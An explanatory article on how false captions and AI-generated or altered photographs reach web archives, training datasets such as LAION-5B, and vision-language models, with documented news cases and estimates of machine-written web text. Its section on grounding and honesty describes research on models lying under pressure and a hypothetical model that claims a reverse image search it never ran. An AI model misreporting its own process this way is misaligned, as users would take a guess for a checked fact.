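# Mislabelled and synthetic media in the historical record that AI systems learn from

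## How photographs and captions become training data, and how they go wrong

Vision-language models are AI systems that take in images and text and answer in text. Much of what they learn about how real events looked comes from pictures on the web and the text attached to them. Some of that text is false, as when a photograph of one flood circulates under the name of another. Some of the pictures are synthetic, meaning an AI system made or altered them, and viewers are often not told. A model trained on this material may give wrong answers about the past, or right answers for bad reasons. How this could happen depends on the way a photograph becomes a training example.

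### From the camera to the web page

Suppose a news photographer in the invented town of Velm photographs a man carrying a child through a flooded street on 14 May 2016. Her agency will want certain facts in the caption. The Associated Press formula, which Revolutions in Communication's *Write a caption* reproduces for journalism students, requires the people and the action, the place, and the date. CUNY Journalism's *Photo Filing and Ethics Guidelines* also call for the formal name of the location and, where readers need it, a sentence or two of background.

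The photographer also fills in a set of fields inside the image file. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, defines these fields in its photo metadata guide. They include the creator, the date, a description and two separate locations, one for the camera and one for what the picture shows, since a photographer with a long lens may be across a border from her subject. Software writes these entries into the file's header, so an exact copy of the file includes them.

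A newspaper publishes the picture on its website with the agency caption underneath. The page's code also contains alt text, a short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users and that browsers display when the image fails to load. The caption gives the facts of the event, while the alt text describes what a sighted reader would see, and IPTC's guide advises against copying neighbouring text into it. So a conscientious web editor writes "A man carries a child through a flooded street", leaving out the town and date because screen-reader users can hear them in the caption.

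WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation that scans the home pages of a million popular websites every year, found 58.6 million images, of which 18.5% lacked alt text. Among the images that had alt text, 13.4% had text of doubtful use, such as the word "image", a file name, or a repeat of the words next to it. *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* (Wissiak) puts that share at 10.8% in the 2026 scan. An automatic scan cannot tell whether well-formed alt text is true, so these figures do not include false descriptions.

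Seven years after the flood, a blogger comes across the picture on a social network, where it has already lost its caption. Such losses are common. Tests in IPTC's *Photo Metadata Research* found that some social media sites remove the embedded creator, copyright note and description, while others preserve them better. The blogger believes the street is in Karsa, another invented town, which flooded that week, so he posts the picture with the alt text "Flood in Karsa, June 2023". The web now holds two copies of one photograph with different texts.

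### From the web page to the dataset

Common Crawl, a US non-profit, has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes them as an open archive, adding a new snapshot roughly every month. LAION, another non-profit, used this archive to build a very large public collection of image-text pairs. Each pair is a picture and the text beside it on a web page, which together make one training example.

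In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how their software searched the code of the archived pages for images with alt text. It estimated the language of each text, downloaded the picture, and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image. About 50 billion pairs reached the last step, in which a model named CLIP converted each picture and each text into a list of numbers. The software then scored how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction (their cosine similarity) and deleted English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed around 90% of the candidates and left the 5.85 billion pairs that became LAION-5B. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that DataComp, a later collection, follows similar steps, with extra classifiers for toxic material. Shirali and Hardt (2024) point out in *What Makes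 ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that the CLIP filter does the job that human annotators did for ImageNet, the standard image collection of the previous decade.

Both copies of the Velm photograph would probably pass the similarity filter. The score reflects how well the words match the visible content, and "Flood in Karsa, June 2023" matches a picture of a flooded street. The false pair is also more informative than the newspaper's, whose alt text names no town. The agency caption was correct, but it was visible text on the page, and the procedure collected only alt text. Nothing in the finished dataset would expose the conflict either, because each entry contains only an identifier, the picture's web address, the text, the image dimensions, the similarity score, and scores for watermarks and unsafe content, with no field for the photographer, the place or the date.

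A much-copied photograph can enter a training set many times. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. Many curators now remove duplicates, and some also exclude whole sources. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, leaves out any picture whose web address contains the name of a known stock-photo provider, such as Getty. Getty also distributes news photographs, so this filter may discard some carefully captioned pictures.

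It is hard to establish how far this history applies to the models people use today. Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using LAION-5B in deployed systems without careful study, yet Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a subset of it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have since become more guarded about their training data, and that Stability AI's public description of a 2024 model mentions little more than "a wide variety of data". Outsiders can inspect only the open datasets, so conclusions about closed ones rest partly on analogy.

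### From the dataset to the model

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the web, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Their contrastive training program takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and gives every picture and every text a position in a shared space. It then adjusts the model using a loss function that penalises wrong matches, so that each picture moves closer to its own text and away from the other 32,767.

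A picture's "own" text is the text that accompanied it on the web, so the blogger's pair rewards the model for placing the Velm street near the words "Karsa, June 2023". One pair among hundreds of millions will hardly affect the model by itself, and it would take experiments to find out what many repetitions do. But place names do generally affect what models learn. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned, to some extent, to tell where a photograph came from, without being trained specifically for that task.

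CLIP can match pictures to texts but cannot hold a conversation, so developers attach a language model to add that ability. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder that turns an image into a sequence of numerical tokens, a language model that produces the answer, and a mechanism that connects them. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model with this design from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers first trained only the connecting part, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and related material, and then the whole model, on about a trillion tokens of mixed images and text. Web captions are still important in such systems, and *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) describes caption data, consisting of short alt texts, as the main source of visual ability in practice.

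Developers know that alt text is poor, and many now replace it with model-written captions, a practice called recaptioning. *Mage-VL* (2026) recaptioned all of its roughly 350 million image-caption pairs. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that an encoder trained on regenerated captions did slightly better than one trained on alt text.

The effect of recaptioning on a false caption depends on what the rewriting model receives. If it receives only the picture, the name Karsa disappears, but Velm would too. The new caption may describe the water, the man and the child very well without connecting them to any event, unless the model guesses one. The Qwen team also gives its rewriting model the original web text, which preserves names and dates that a picture could not supply but can repeat a false name in a longer, more fluent sentence. Qwen3-VL also learns from interleaved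 documents, which are web pages with their text and images in the original order, so the newspaper's visible caption and the blogger's post can still reach it.

### Five faults

Researchers often use "caption noise" for any mismatch between a picture and its text. The term is too broad for historical pictures, because useless captions and false ones do different kinds of damage. It also leaves out faults in the picture itself. The examples below use the same invented floods.

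| Fault | Example | What the pixels can show |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant caption | The alt text of the Velm photograph is "IMG_2047, click to enlarge" | The mismatch, to anyone who compares picture and words |
| Misattribution | The genuine Velm photograph appears as "Flood in Karsa, June 2023" | Usually nothing, though a street sign or number plate may give the place away |
| AI-enhanced photograph | Software enlarges the Velm photograph and supplies crisp features for a blurred face | Sometimes traces of processing; a comparison with the original shows what changed |
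| Undisclosed synthetic picture of a real event | A dam broke at Karsa with no camera present, and a website presents a generated image of it as a photograph | Possibly signs of generation, but not whether the dam broke |
| Synthetic picture of an event that never happened | An account posts a generated image of soldiers firing on flood victims in Velm, where there were no soldiers | Possibly signs of generation, but not whether anyone fired |

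Image forensics cannot detect misattribution, because the picture itself is authentic. Khatiwada (2026), in *NEPOOC-M*, collected 545 pictures from Nepali media, most of them from fact-checkers, and paired each with one true and one false caption. Models that received only the images performed near chance, because each image appeared with both captions. Models that received only the captions scored about 95%, but they got many of the answers from punctuation and caption length. When Khatiwada retrained them on captions without punctuation, their scores fell by about 21 points.

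Settling such cases requires knowledge of the world outside the frame. One official in Nepal's Madhesh Province used photographs of Delhi as proof of road and building work in his own province, and catching the error requires someone to recognise Delhi. Khatiwada sorts false captions by whether they get the time, the place, the person or the whole event wrong, with a separate category for other inaccuracies. Invented events made up 54.9% of his cases and mistaken identity only 1.8%. Those shares describe cases that fact-checkers chose to examine, and the proportions across the web may differ.

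Whether a machine made an image and whether the event it shows took place are separate questions. The generated picture of the Karsa dam may have a true caption, but a model that learns from it gets the event right and details wrong, such as the shape of the breach, the height of the water and the people on the bank. The picture of the soldiers can teach a model that a massacre took place when it didn't. Disclosure would help in both cases. IPTC's standard now has fields for the AI system and the prompt used to make an image, and Content Credentials attach a signed record of its origin. But a dataset that keeps only an image's web address and alt text discards this information.

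### Grounding and honesty

Grounding is the degree to which a model's statements rest on evidence about the thing described. Honesty means asserting only what the model's own information supports, without misstating its confidence or how it reached an answer. People tend to confuse both with being correct, which is a serious mistake on this subject.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, make part of the distinction testable. They call a model accurate when its belief matches the truth, and say it lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true. The researchers first pressure a model to assert something false, then ask it about the same matter several times in neutral terms. They treat the answer it gives consistently to the neutral questions as its belief, leaving open whether models believe anything in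 the human sense. Among 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, accuracy correlated strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as computing power increased (−0.60). Cleaner training data might well improve accuracy, then, without improving honesty.

A model trained on many copies of the blogger's photograph and caption might answer "Karsa, 2023" when shown the Velm photograph and asked where it comes from. The answer is wrong, and it is badly grounded because it rests on a caption that belongs to another flood. It is still honest, because it matches what the model learned in training. It would be dishonest only if, for example, the model gave different answers when asked repeatedly and still claimed to be certain.

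Another model answers "Velm, 2016" and adds that a reverse image search confirmed this. The place and date are correct, but the answer is dishonest because the model ran no search, and the conversation log, which is part of its input, contains none. The user will treat a guess as a checked fact. The broader definition of honesty covers this case because it depends on what the model's information supports and does not require proof of a plan to deceive. Ren and colleagues' definition requires intent, so it might not count the answer as a lie if the model produced the phrase merely because similar phrases often follow such questions.

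### What the evidence has to establish

A chatbot's mistake about a photograph is not enough to show that a contaminated record caused it, because that explanation requires four things. First, the faults must exist in some quantity on the web and in archives. Second, they must get into training sets despite filtering, deduplication and recaptioning. Third, they must change what a model learns, which is far from certain when true copies of a picture outnumber false ones. Fourth, that change must affect the model's output when people use it.

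Different kinds of evidence bear on each link. Documented cases show that a fault can occur, and measurements of the web and of open datasets give some idea of how common it is and how much gets through. Training experiments, in which researchers alter captions or add generated images and compare the resulting models, can isolate an effect on learning. Tests of deployed models are closest to what users encounter, but they provide the weakest evidence about causes. A chatbot that places the Velm photograph in Karsa may have learned the error in training, found the blogger's page a moment earlier through a web search, or guessed. Only an error learned in training would complete the chain, and an outsider usually cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

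## Documented cases of false pictures and captions entering archives

Publishers rely on news agencies' picture collections, which are among the most carefully captioned in the world, because someone is supposed to have checked the contents. False material in an agency database is therefore more worrying than the same material on a blog. In early March 2026 ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed roughly 1,000 photographs of Iran from its database because it suspected that some of them had been manipulated with AI. The photographs came from the Iranian agency SalamPix.

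### SalamPix

Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, trace how the pictures spread. SalamPix supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them on to ANP and to three German picture databases, dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. The Dutch news service RTL Nieuws took three of the pictures from ANP for its website and app. The magazine Der Spiegel got its copies from the German databases, and DW published some too. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* also names Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern, Welt and others. An Iranian photographer later admitted that he had put pictures into the agency's system without labelling them. He had taken them from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces with a large propaganda operation.

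Several organisations could have stopped the pictures. Paul Melcher, a former photo-agency executive, explains in Kaptur, a website about the image business, why none did. ANP handles around 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, and DW receives about 140,000. Checking each of DW's pictures for ten seconds would take nearly fifty people working eight-hour shifts. So agencies vet a supplier once and then accept what it sends. German courts have formalised this practice in a doctrine called the *Agenturprivileg*, or agency privilege, which generally protects publishers that run a recognised agency's material unchecked, unless they have a concrete reason to doubt it. Abaca trusted SalamPix, the databases trusted Abaca, and the newsrooms trusted the databases. A picture held in four databases could look well attested, although all four relied on Abaca's decision to trust SalamPix.

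After a tip from the Belgian agency Belga, ANP examined the pictures' metadata, ran forensic checks, found several signs that they were not authentic and blocked SalamPix. It also warned RTL, which took down its three pictures and explained why. Der Spiegel then sent five suspect pictures to Neuramancer, a German image-forensics company. Neuramancer judged three of them likely to be AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of the supreme leader Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. It found traces of the image generator Flux 2 in a fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, and nothing suspicious in the fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls.

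ANP removed everything from a supplier it no longer trusted, so its figure of 1,000 counts the pictures withdrawn, not the fakes, and probably includes genuine photographs. Any such loss matters because authentic pictures are part of the evidence of Iran's crackdown on recent protests, which killed between 7,000 and 36,500 civilians, according to estimates cited by The Decoder.

One of the fakes supposedly shows that crackdown. A man in black holds a gun, and the caption places him in Tehran on 8 January 2026, among security forces firing on demonstrators. His shoes do not match and part of his right hand is missing. Security forces did suppress the protests violently, so the caption may describe a real event even though the man never existed. The picture's origin remains unclear, and the photographer's admission does not explain it very well, because the Revolutionary Guards had no obvious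 reason to circulate an image of the state shooting its own citizens.

Baig and Kietzmann also reviewed older SalamPix material. One picture supposedly shows protesters clashing with security forces in the city of Mahabad in November 2022. It has deformed fingers, some of which look wooden, as well as misaligned windows and a distorted face. They regard these as typical AI errors of that time. If SalamPix filed the picture when the caption suggests, it circulated for more than three years before the scandal. But the caption's date does not establish when the picture was made, and the published evidence that it is AI-generated consists of visible errors, without a laboratory finding like Neuramancer's.

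After the first reports, many photo agencies blocked SalamPix or sent out kill notices, which instruct clients to withdraw a picture they have already received. DW removed every SalamPix picture it had published and put a correction under each article it changed. These measures work well for an agency's customers, but they don't affect copies that other people have made from a customer's website or a page that Common Crawl saved in the meantime. A dataset built like LAION-5B lists web addresses, so anyone who downloads its pictures after a withdrawal will find the file missing, but a developer who downloaded them earlier still has it with its original text. A program that collects only alt text will also miss DW's corrections, which are in the visible text. It would collect the warning in DW's fact-check, where the alt text of the lead picture describes the image as fake and AI-generated.

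Melcher is fairly relaxed about the affair because news photography had forgeries long before AI. The Los Angeles Times fired Brian Walski in 2003 for merging two frames into one. Reuters withdrew all 920 of Adnan Hajj's photographs in 2006 after he had thickened the smoke in a picture of Beirut. In 2008 the news agency AFP distributed a missile picture from the Revolutionary Guards in which an added fourth rocket hid a misfire, and the New York Times exposed it within a day. Melcher argues that news organisations usually catch their errors after publication, as they did in 2026. That may be good enough for readers, who can see a correction, but it is less reassuring for training data because a crawler may collect the picture before the correction appears.

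### Real scenes with invented detail

Some of the most confusing pictures of the same war started as real photographs. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes a sharp picture of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet, which was widely shared and published by media outlets. The pilot appears to have four fingers on each hand, and AFP's fact-checkers found that the file contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies images made with Google's AI tools.

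The fake picture appears to show a real scene. A video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, satellite images confirmed the location, and Kuwait was reported that day to have shot down three US warplanes by mistake. AFP also found an earlier, blurred copy of the picture on Telegram that matched the sharp one exactly, except that it had none of the detail in the pilot's face. Detection tools classified the blurred copy as real, so the sharp one was quite possibly made from it.

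A second picture showed an enormous blaze near the airport at Erbil in Iraq, which Iranian strikes had targeted on 1 March. The fire was real, but in the original picture the flames and column of smoke are far smaller and the colours duller. As with the invented dam at Karsa, a model trained on the altered picture would learn false visual details even if the caption were true, in this case the size of the fire.

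The consequences can be worse when the altered detail is small. In January 2026 federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, and someone used an AI tool to enhance a grainy frame from a genuine video of the shooting. The frame shows Pretti falling to his knees with an officer's gun at his head and a phone in his hand. The enhanced version went viral, and some social media users mistook the phone for a weapon, an error that bears directly on whether the agents had any reason to shoot.

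Enhancement invites such mistakes because a blurred frame lacks the detail of a sharp one, so the software fills it in with a plausible guess. Evangelos Kanoulas, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that the result may look more real than the original. A curator who discarded every file with a SynthID watermark would lose the picture of the pilot, who really did come down in Kuwait, but keeping such files would admit invented faces and hands.

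Governments have also published altered photographs of real events. On 22 January 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a picture of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, in which her face is calm. AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) reports that the White House account posted a version the same day that had been altered to show her crying, and did not disclose the change. Fortune (2026) points out that the administration had been openly sharing cartoonlike AI imagery, but that this picture raised new alarm because it was realistic.

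Eight months later Donald Trump posted a picture of the Chinese president Xi Jinping's arrival at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. It shows Trump standing upright and saluting as a B-1 bomber flies over the two men. Press photographs of the moment show him grimacing. Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, lists further differences: one of Trump's gloves seems to be missing, the aircraft and Xi look different, and the woman behind Trump, whom others identified as his chief of protocol, Monica Crowley, has a different face and clothes. According to AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI*, the image appears to have been altered with AI. Artuch (2026), in *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA*, concluded that it was. Madsen did not find out who made the changes.

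This picture changes what a head of state did at a ceremony, which goes well beyond enhancement. It was easy to expose because press photographers were there and their pictures were available within hours. The Kuwaiti scene had much less coverage, and AFP needed a video, satellite images and a lucky find on Telegram to establish the facts. Future archivists will have good reason to keep Trump's version too, because a president's posts are part of the record of his presidency, but it will need a caption explaining what it is.

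Even careful newsrooms can get that caption wrong. Artuch's article for the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE has alt text stating that the picture bears a "created with AI" stamp. In the code of AFP's article, the description of the genuine photograph uses the words "jibe with" to relate it to the image Trump posted. This means that the two agree, which is roughly the opposite of what the article reports.

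### The photograph from Berdychiv

One of the best-known photographs of the Holocaust had the wrong place in its title for more than sixty years. It shows a man in German uniform pointing a pistol at the head of a man kneeling at the edge of a pit full of bodies, while other soldiers look on. According to ArtDependence's *New Details revealed about Infamous “Last Jew of Vinnitsa” Photo*, Ed Moss, a Polish Jewish survivor, got the picture from an American soldier in Munich in 1945. Moss emigrated to Chicago and presented it in 1961, during the trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, a chief organiser of the genocide. It became famous as "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa", after a Ukrainian city. Those words were apparently written on the back of the print, according to PetaPixel's *Historian Finally Identifies Nazi in Infamous Holocaust Photo Using AI* (2025). The picture was also known as "Seventy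 Jews and One Aryan".

The German historian Jürgen Matthäus, a former head of research at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, spent years looking for the photograph's origin. DW reports that he compared historical and present-day images and placed the scene in Berdychiv, a city about 50 miles north of Vinnitsa that was once a centre of Jewish life. PetaPixel gives the exact spot as the citadel and calls the identification almost certain. Readers of his early findings sent him tips about the gunman. One reader, a retired teacher, thought the man resembled his wife's uncle, Jakobus Onnen, a schoolteacher who had joined the SS. Relatives supplied photographs of Onnen, and volunteers from the investigative group Bellingcat used AI to compare the faces. The victim remains unidentified. Matthäus could not establish who took the photograph, but he suspects a soldier of the regular German army.

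Headlines such as *How AI Cracked an 84-Year WWII Mystery* (2025) overstate the software's role. A family's testimony already supported the identification of the killer, and the software added further support. A historian corrected the location by comparing pictures.

News reports of the correction then introduced new errors. Jewish News' *AI identifies Nazi in one of the Holocaust's most haunting images* dates the photograph to 28 July 1941, while PetaPixel dates it to 28 June. July must be right, since German troops did not reach Berdychiv until that month. ArtDependence gives Moss's first name as Ed, while JNS, a Jewish news agency, gives it as Al.

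The old title has also survived the correction. JNS prints the picture as the photograph "known as 'The Last Jew in Vinnitsa'" and then gives Berdychiv as the place. The Jewish News caption opens with the old title and mentions Berdychiv only at the end, and Smithsonian magazine also introduces the picture under that title. The editors had little choice, because readers recognise and search for the picture by that name. A person understands from "known as" that the title may be wrong, but contrastive training has no separate step for checking such a qualification, so a model could learn from a caption like this to associate the picture with both cities. The people who wrote these captions had read about the correction, whereas earlier writers had no reason to mention Berdychiv. These few examples cannot show how many copies still place the scene in Vinnitsa, but they show why a correction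 may add the right name without removing the wrong one.

Recent footage is usually easier to correct. On 13 June 2025, the first day of that year's conflict with Israel, Iranian state television broadcast footage of missiles exploding over the sea. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, ran a basic reverse image search and found that the footage had no apparent connection to Iran. A reverse image search depends on an earlier copy with better information, but the earlier copies of the Berdychiv photograph contained the mistake.

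### Invented photographs of the past

Other pictures have no genuine original, or only a loose connection to one. *AI fakes distort Australia's past* (Driver, 2025), written for the Australian news agency AAP, collects examples from social media. One supposedly shows an Australian or New Zealand soldier carrying a wounded Turk to safety at Gallipoli in 1915. The wounded man has no left hand. Peter Stanley, a historian of the campaign, noticed that the uniforms were wrong and that the army introduced the helmet only later. Pictures of the Emu War, a failed attempt in the 1930s to cull emus with machine guns, show soldiers fighting oversized birds at close quarters, and one bird looks like an ostrich.

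Several of Driver's examples are harder to classify because they seem to start from real photographs. A genuine picture from 1931 shows the trainer's son sitting on the racehorse Phar Lap. In the altered version, the boy wears Velcro shoes, which first went on sale more than twenty years after the horse died. Another picture replaces a worker photographed on the Sydney Harbour Bridge in 1945 and changes the city behind him. A third, of a triple-decker train, seems to have begun as an April Fool's joke. Other accounts later reposted it without that context, which can create a false record even if nobody intends to deceive.

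DW's *Fact check* (2026), on "historical" AI videos, describes supposed surveillance footage of the Chernobyl disaster with a spelling mistake in its on-screen text. It also covers a YouTube video of US soldiers with their flag on Iwo Jima, which someone generated from Joe Rosenthal's famous 1945 photograph. Real footage of that moment exists, because a Marine cameraman, Bill Genaust, stood near Rosenthal and filmed the flag-raising in colour. DW says that no authentic film exists, so the fact-check itself adds a small error to the record.

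Historians worry about fake pictures for several reasons, only some of which depend on viewers being fooled. Stanley called the Gallipoli picture a "pathetic, contemptible forgery", but he expects later ones to be more convincing. He fears that "newly discovered" photographs will appear in support of contested claims, for example about the massacre of Aboriginal people at Coniston or a Japanese landing in Queensland in 1942 that never took place. Roland Meyer, a media researcher, told DW that generated pictures mostly repeat the clichés of earlier depictions, since the training data includes paintings, film scenes and video games as well as photographs. He thinks large numbers of fakes about the Nazi era could displace authentic documents, partly because the fakes match what people expect to see. AAP has already debunked generated pictures of the Holocaust. The historian Jürgen Zimmerer objects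 more generally that showing a scene one way shuts out other ways it could have happened.

Taken strictly, Zimmerer's objection would also rule out honest reconstructions, including much museum work. Archaeologists at Pompeii recently used AI to show how one victim of the eruption in AD 79 may have looked. They wanted to make their research easier to understand, worked from excavated evidence, and presented the picture as a scientific reconstruction. This seems legitimate because specialists chose what to show and can defend their choices, and viewers know what they are looking at. A typical viral video meets neither condition, and a label does not make up for the missing expertise. DW found a TikTok video of Pompeii that the platform had correctly labelled as AI-generated, but its heroine wore rather modern dress.

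The archaeologists made the Pompeii reconstruction carefully, but it still has a weakness as training data. Only the text around it identifies it as a reconstruction, and someone could repost it without that text as a portrait of a known Roman.

### Why the cases cannot be added up

Case reports are good evidence of how false pictures and captions enter archives and stay there. SalamPix's pictures reached newsrooms because agencies vetted the supplier and then stopped checking, and the Vinnitsa title lasted because people kept repeating an inscription. But the reports cover only failures that somebody noticed, often through a slip such as a missing finger or a Velcro shoe, or because an original was available for comparison. As image generators improve, fewer fakes will contain such slips. A fall in reported cases could then mean either that archives are keeping out more fakes or that fakes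 have become harder to detect.

Surveys of the image trade give only limited evidence of how many false pictures enter archives. Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover questioned 534 people in the business for a 2026 study that Kaptur summarises. He found that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The percentage treats an outlet that ran one fake the same as one that ran a hundred, and an outlet that never noticed its fakes would presumably report none. Among twelve German agencies that disclosed their holdings, AI images made up 0.015% of the catalogue. That figure is low partly because it includes only images the agencies know to be AI-generated, so SalamPix's pictures would have counted as photographs.

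None of these cases follows a picture from a newsroom's website into a training set, let alone into a model's answer.

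## Measurements of how much of the web is machine-made or mislabelled

To measure how common a fault is, researchers need a random sample from a defined collection and a reliable way to recognise the fault in each item. They come fairly close to this for machine-written text, but they have only small social media samples for synthetic pictures and hardly anything for false captions. The text studies are relevant to pictures too, because most of them sample Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION-5B was built, and because counting synthetic pictures will involve the same difficulties.

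### Machine-written text on a quarter of pages

The most thorough estimate so far comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains, using 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026.

A simple random sample would include few pages from the web's most important sites, because such sites are rare. The researchers therefore ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are, and split the ranking into six tiers. From each snapshot they drew 20,000 domains across the tiers, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, and then picked pages at random within each domain. They weighted the results so that every kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the archive. Because detectors do badly on short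 passages, they left out anything with less than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which was 42% of what Common Crawl had captured.

About 24% of the remaining pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It includes both pages whose whole text a chatbot invented and pages that a person, such as a local historian, wrote and had a chatbot revise.

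The share varies a great deal between kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

The most central tier includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the Financial Times. The two lowest tiers consist of sites for small businesses, local groups and individuals, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. They hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. The gap between the top and bottom tiers hardly changes when Visokay and colleagues compare pages with the same mix of language, length and domain type.

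This pattern is mildly reassuring for historical pictures, because universities, national newspapers and government bodies mostly belong to the better-connected tiers. But a dataset built like LAION-5B gives those sites no extra weight. If the rabbit breeder reposts the Velm photograph with a wrong caption, that image and caption enter the dataset under the same rules as the newspaper's.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

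Every detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. Its sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share of a sample is therefore a mixture of AI pages caught and human pages wrongly accused:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

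true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of pages. The true share of pages containing AI text is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, 39 would contain AI text and the detector would catch 31 of them. It would also flag 29 of the 961 human pages, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

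When AI pages are rare, the estimated share depends heavily on the detector's specificity. If the specificity in this example were 0.99, the same 6% would mean a true share of 6.3%, and if it were 0.94, the true share would be zero. This problem would be extreme in a search for synthetic news pictures. Known AI images made up 0.015% of the holdings in the German agency catalogues that Bauernschmitt surveyed, so a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of genuine photographs would raise about 200 false alarms there for every AI image.

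Visokay and colleagues extend the same idea by using separate error rates for different kinds of page. They measured false alarms on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, so the pages were almost certainly written by humans. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. They also ran 20,100 of the old pages through Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that Open Pangram's flags were mistakes and not early machine text.

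Sensitivity is harder to establish because nobody has a labelled collection of AI pages from the web, so the researchers used test sets of known AI text. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI texts in RAID, a large English test set, but only 36% of AI texts in other languages, and those came from 2023 models. The estimate for non-English pages is therefore less reliable.

A second detector, Binoculars, which judges how predictable a text is to a language model, added little. The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, measures how much better than chance a detector performs. For Binoculars on English and bilingual web pages, the fitted values were between −0.06 and 0.04, which is close to chance. The headline estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. It also assumes that the detector's accuracy shifted once after 2021 and then stayed constant,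 and the narrow credible interval doesn't account for the possibility that this is wrong. If recent chatbots write text that is harder to detect than the model allows, the true share is above 24%.

### Why other estimates run from 10% to 50%

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages in their July 2026 sample. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

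Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive, using the oldest saved copy of each. The share of newly published English websites that their detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted was roughly 35% by mid-2025. The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Graphite, which ran 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl through three detectors. Its report, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, estimates that about half of new articles since early 2025 have been mainly AI-generated.

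| Study | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after November 2022, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

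Much of the spread arises because some studies count new pages and others count all pages. Half of this month's articles could be machine-written even if most of the web still consisted of pages from before 2022. The results also depend on the kind of page counted. Graphite included only pages whose code marks them as articles, a format that many companies have tried producing with AI to attract search traffic. The studies also differ in what they count as machine-written, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautions that many articles are no longer purely the work of a person or a machine.

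The two figures of 35% agree less closely than they seem to, because one covers everything published since late 2022 that was still online in July 2026, and the other covers pages that were new in mid-2025. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew Research Center samples had a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

The plateau in new articles is also a little hard to reconcile with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found. If AI keeps writing half of new articles, its share of the whole web should keep rising, but more slowly as it approaches one half. For the rise to speed up, something else must have changed. People may be replacing old pages faster, or AI text may be spreading through pages that are not articles, such as shop listings and small firms' websites. Changes in detector accuracy could also produce part of the pattern.

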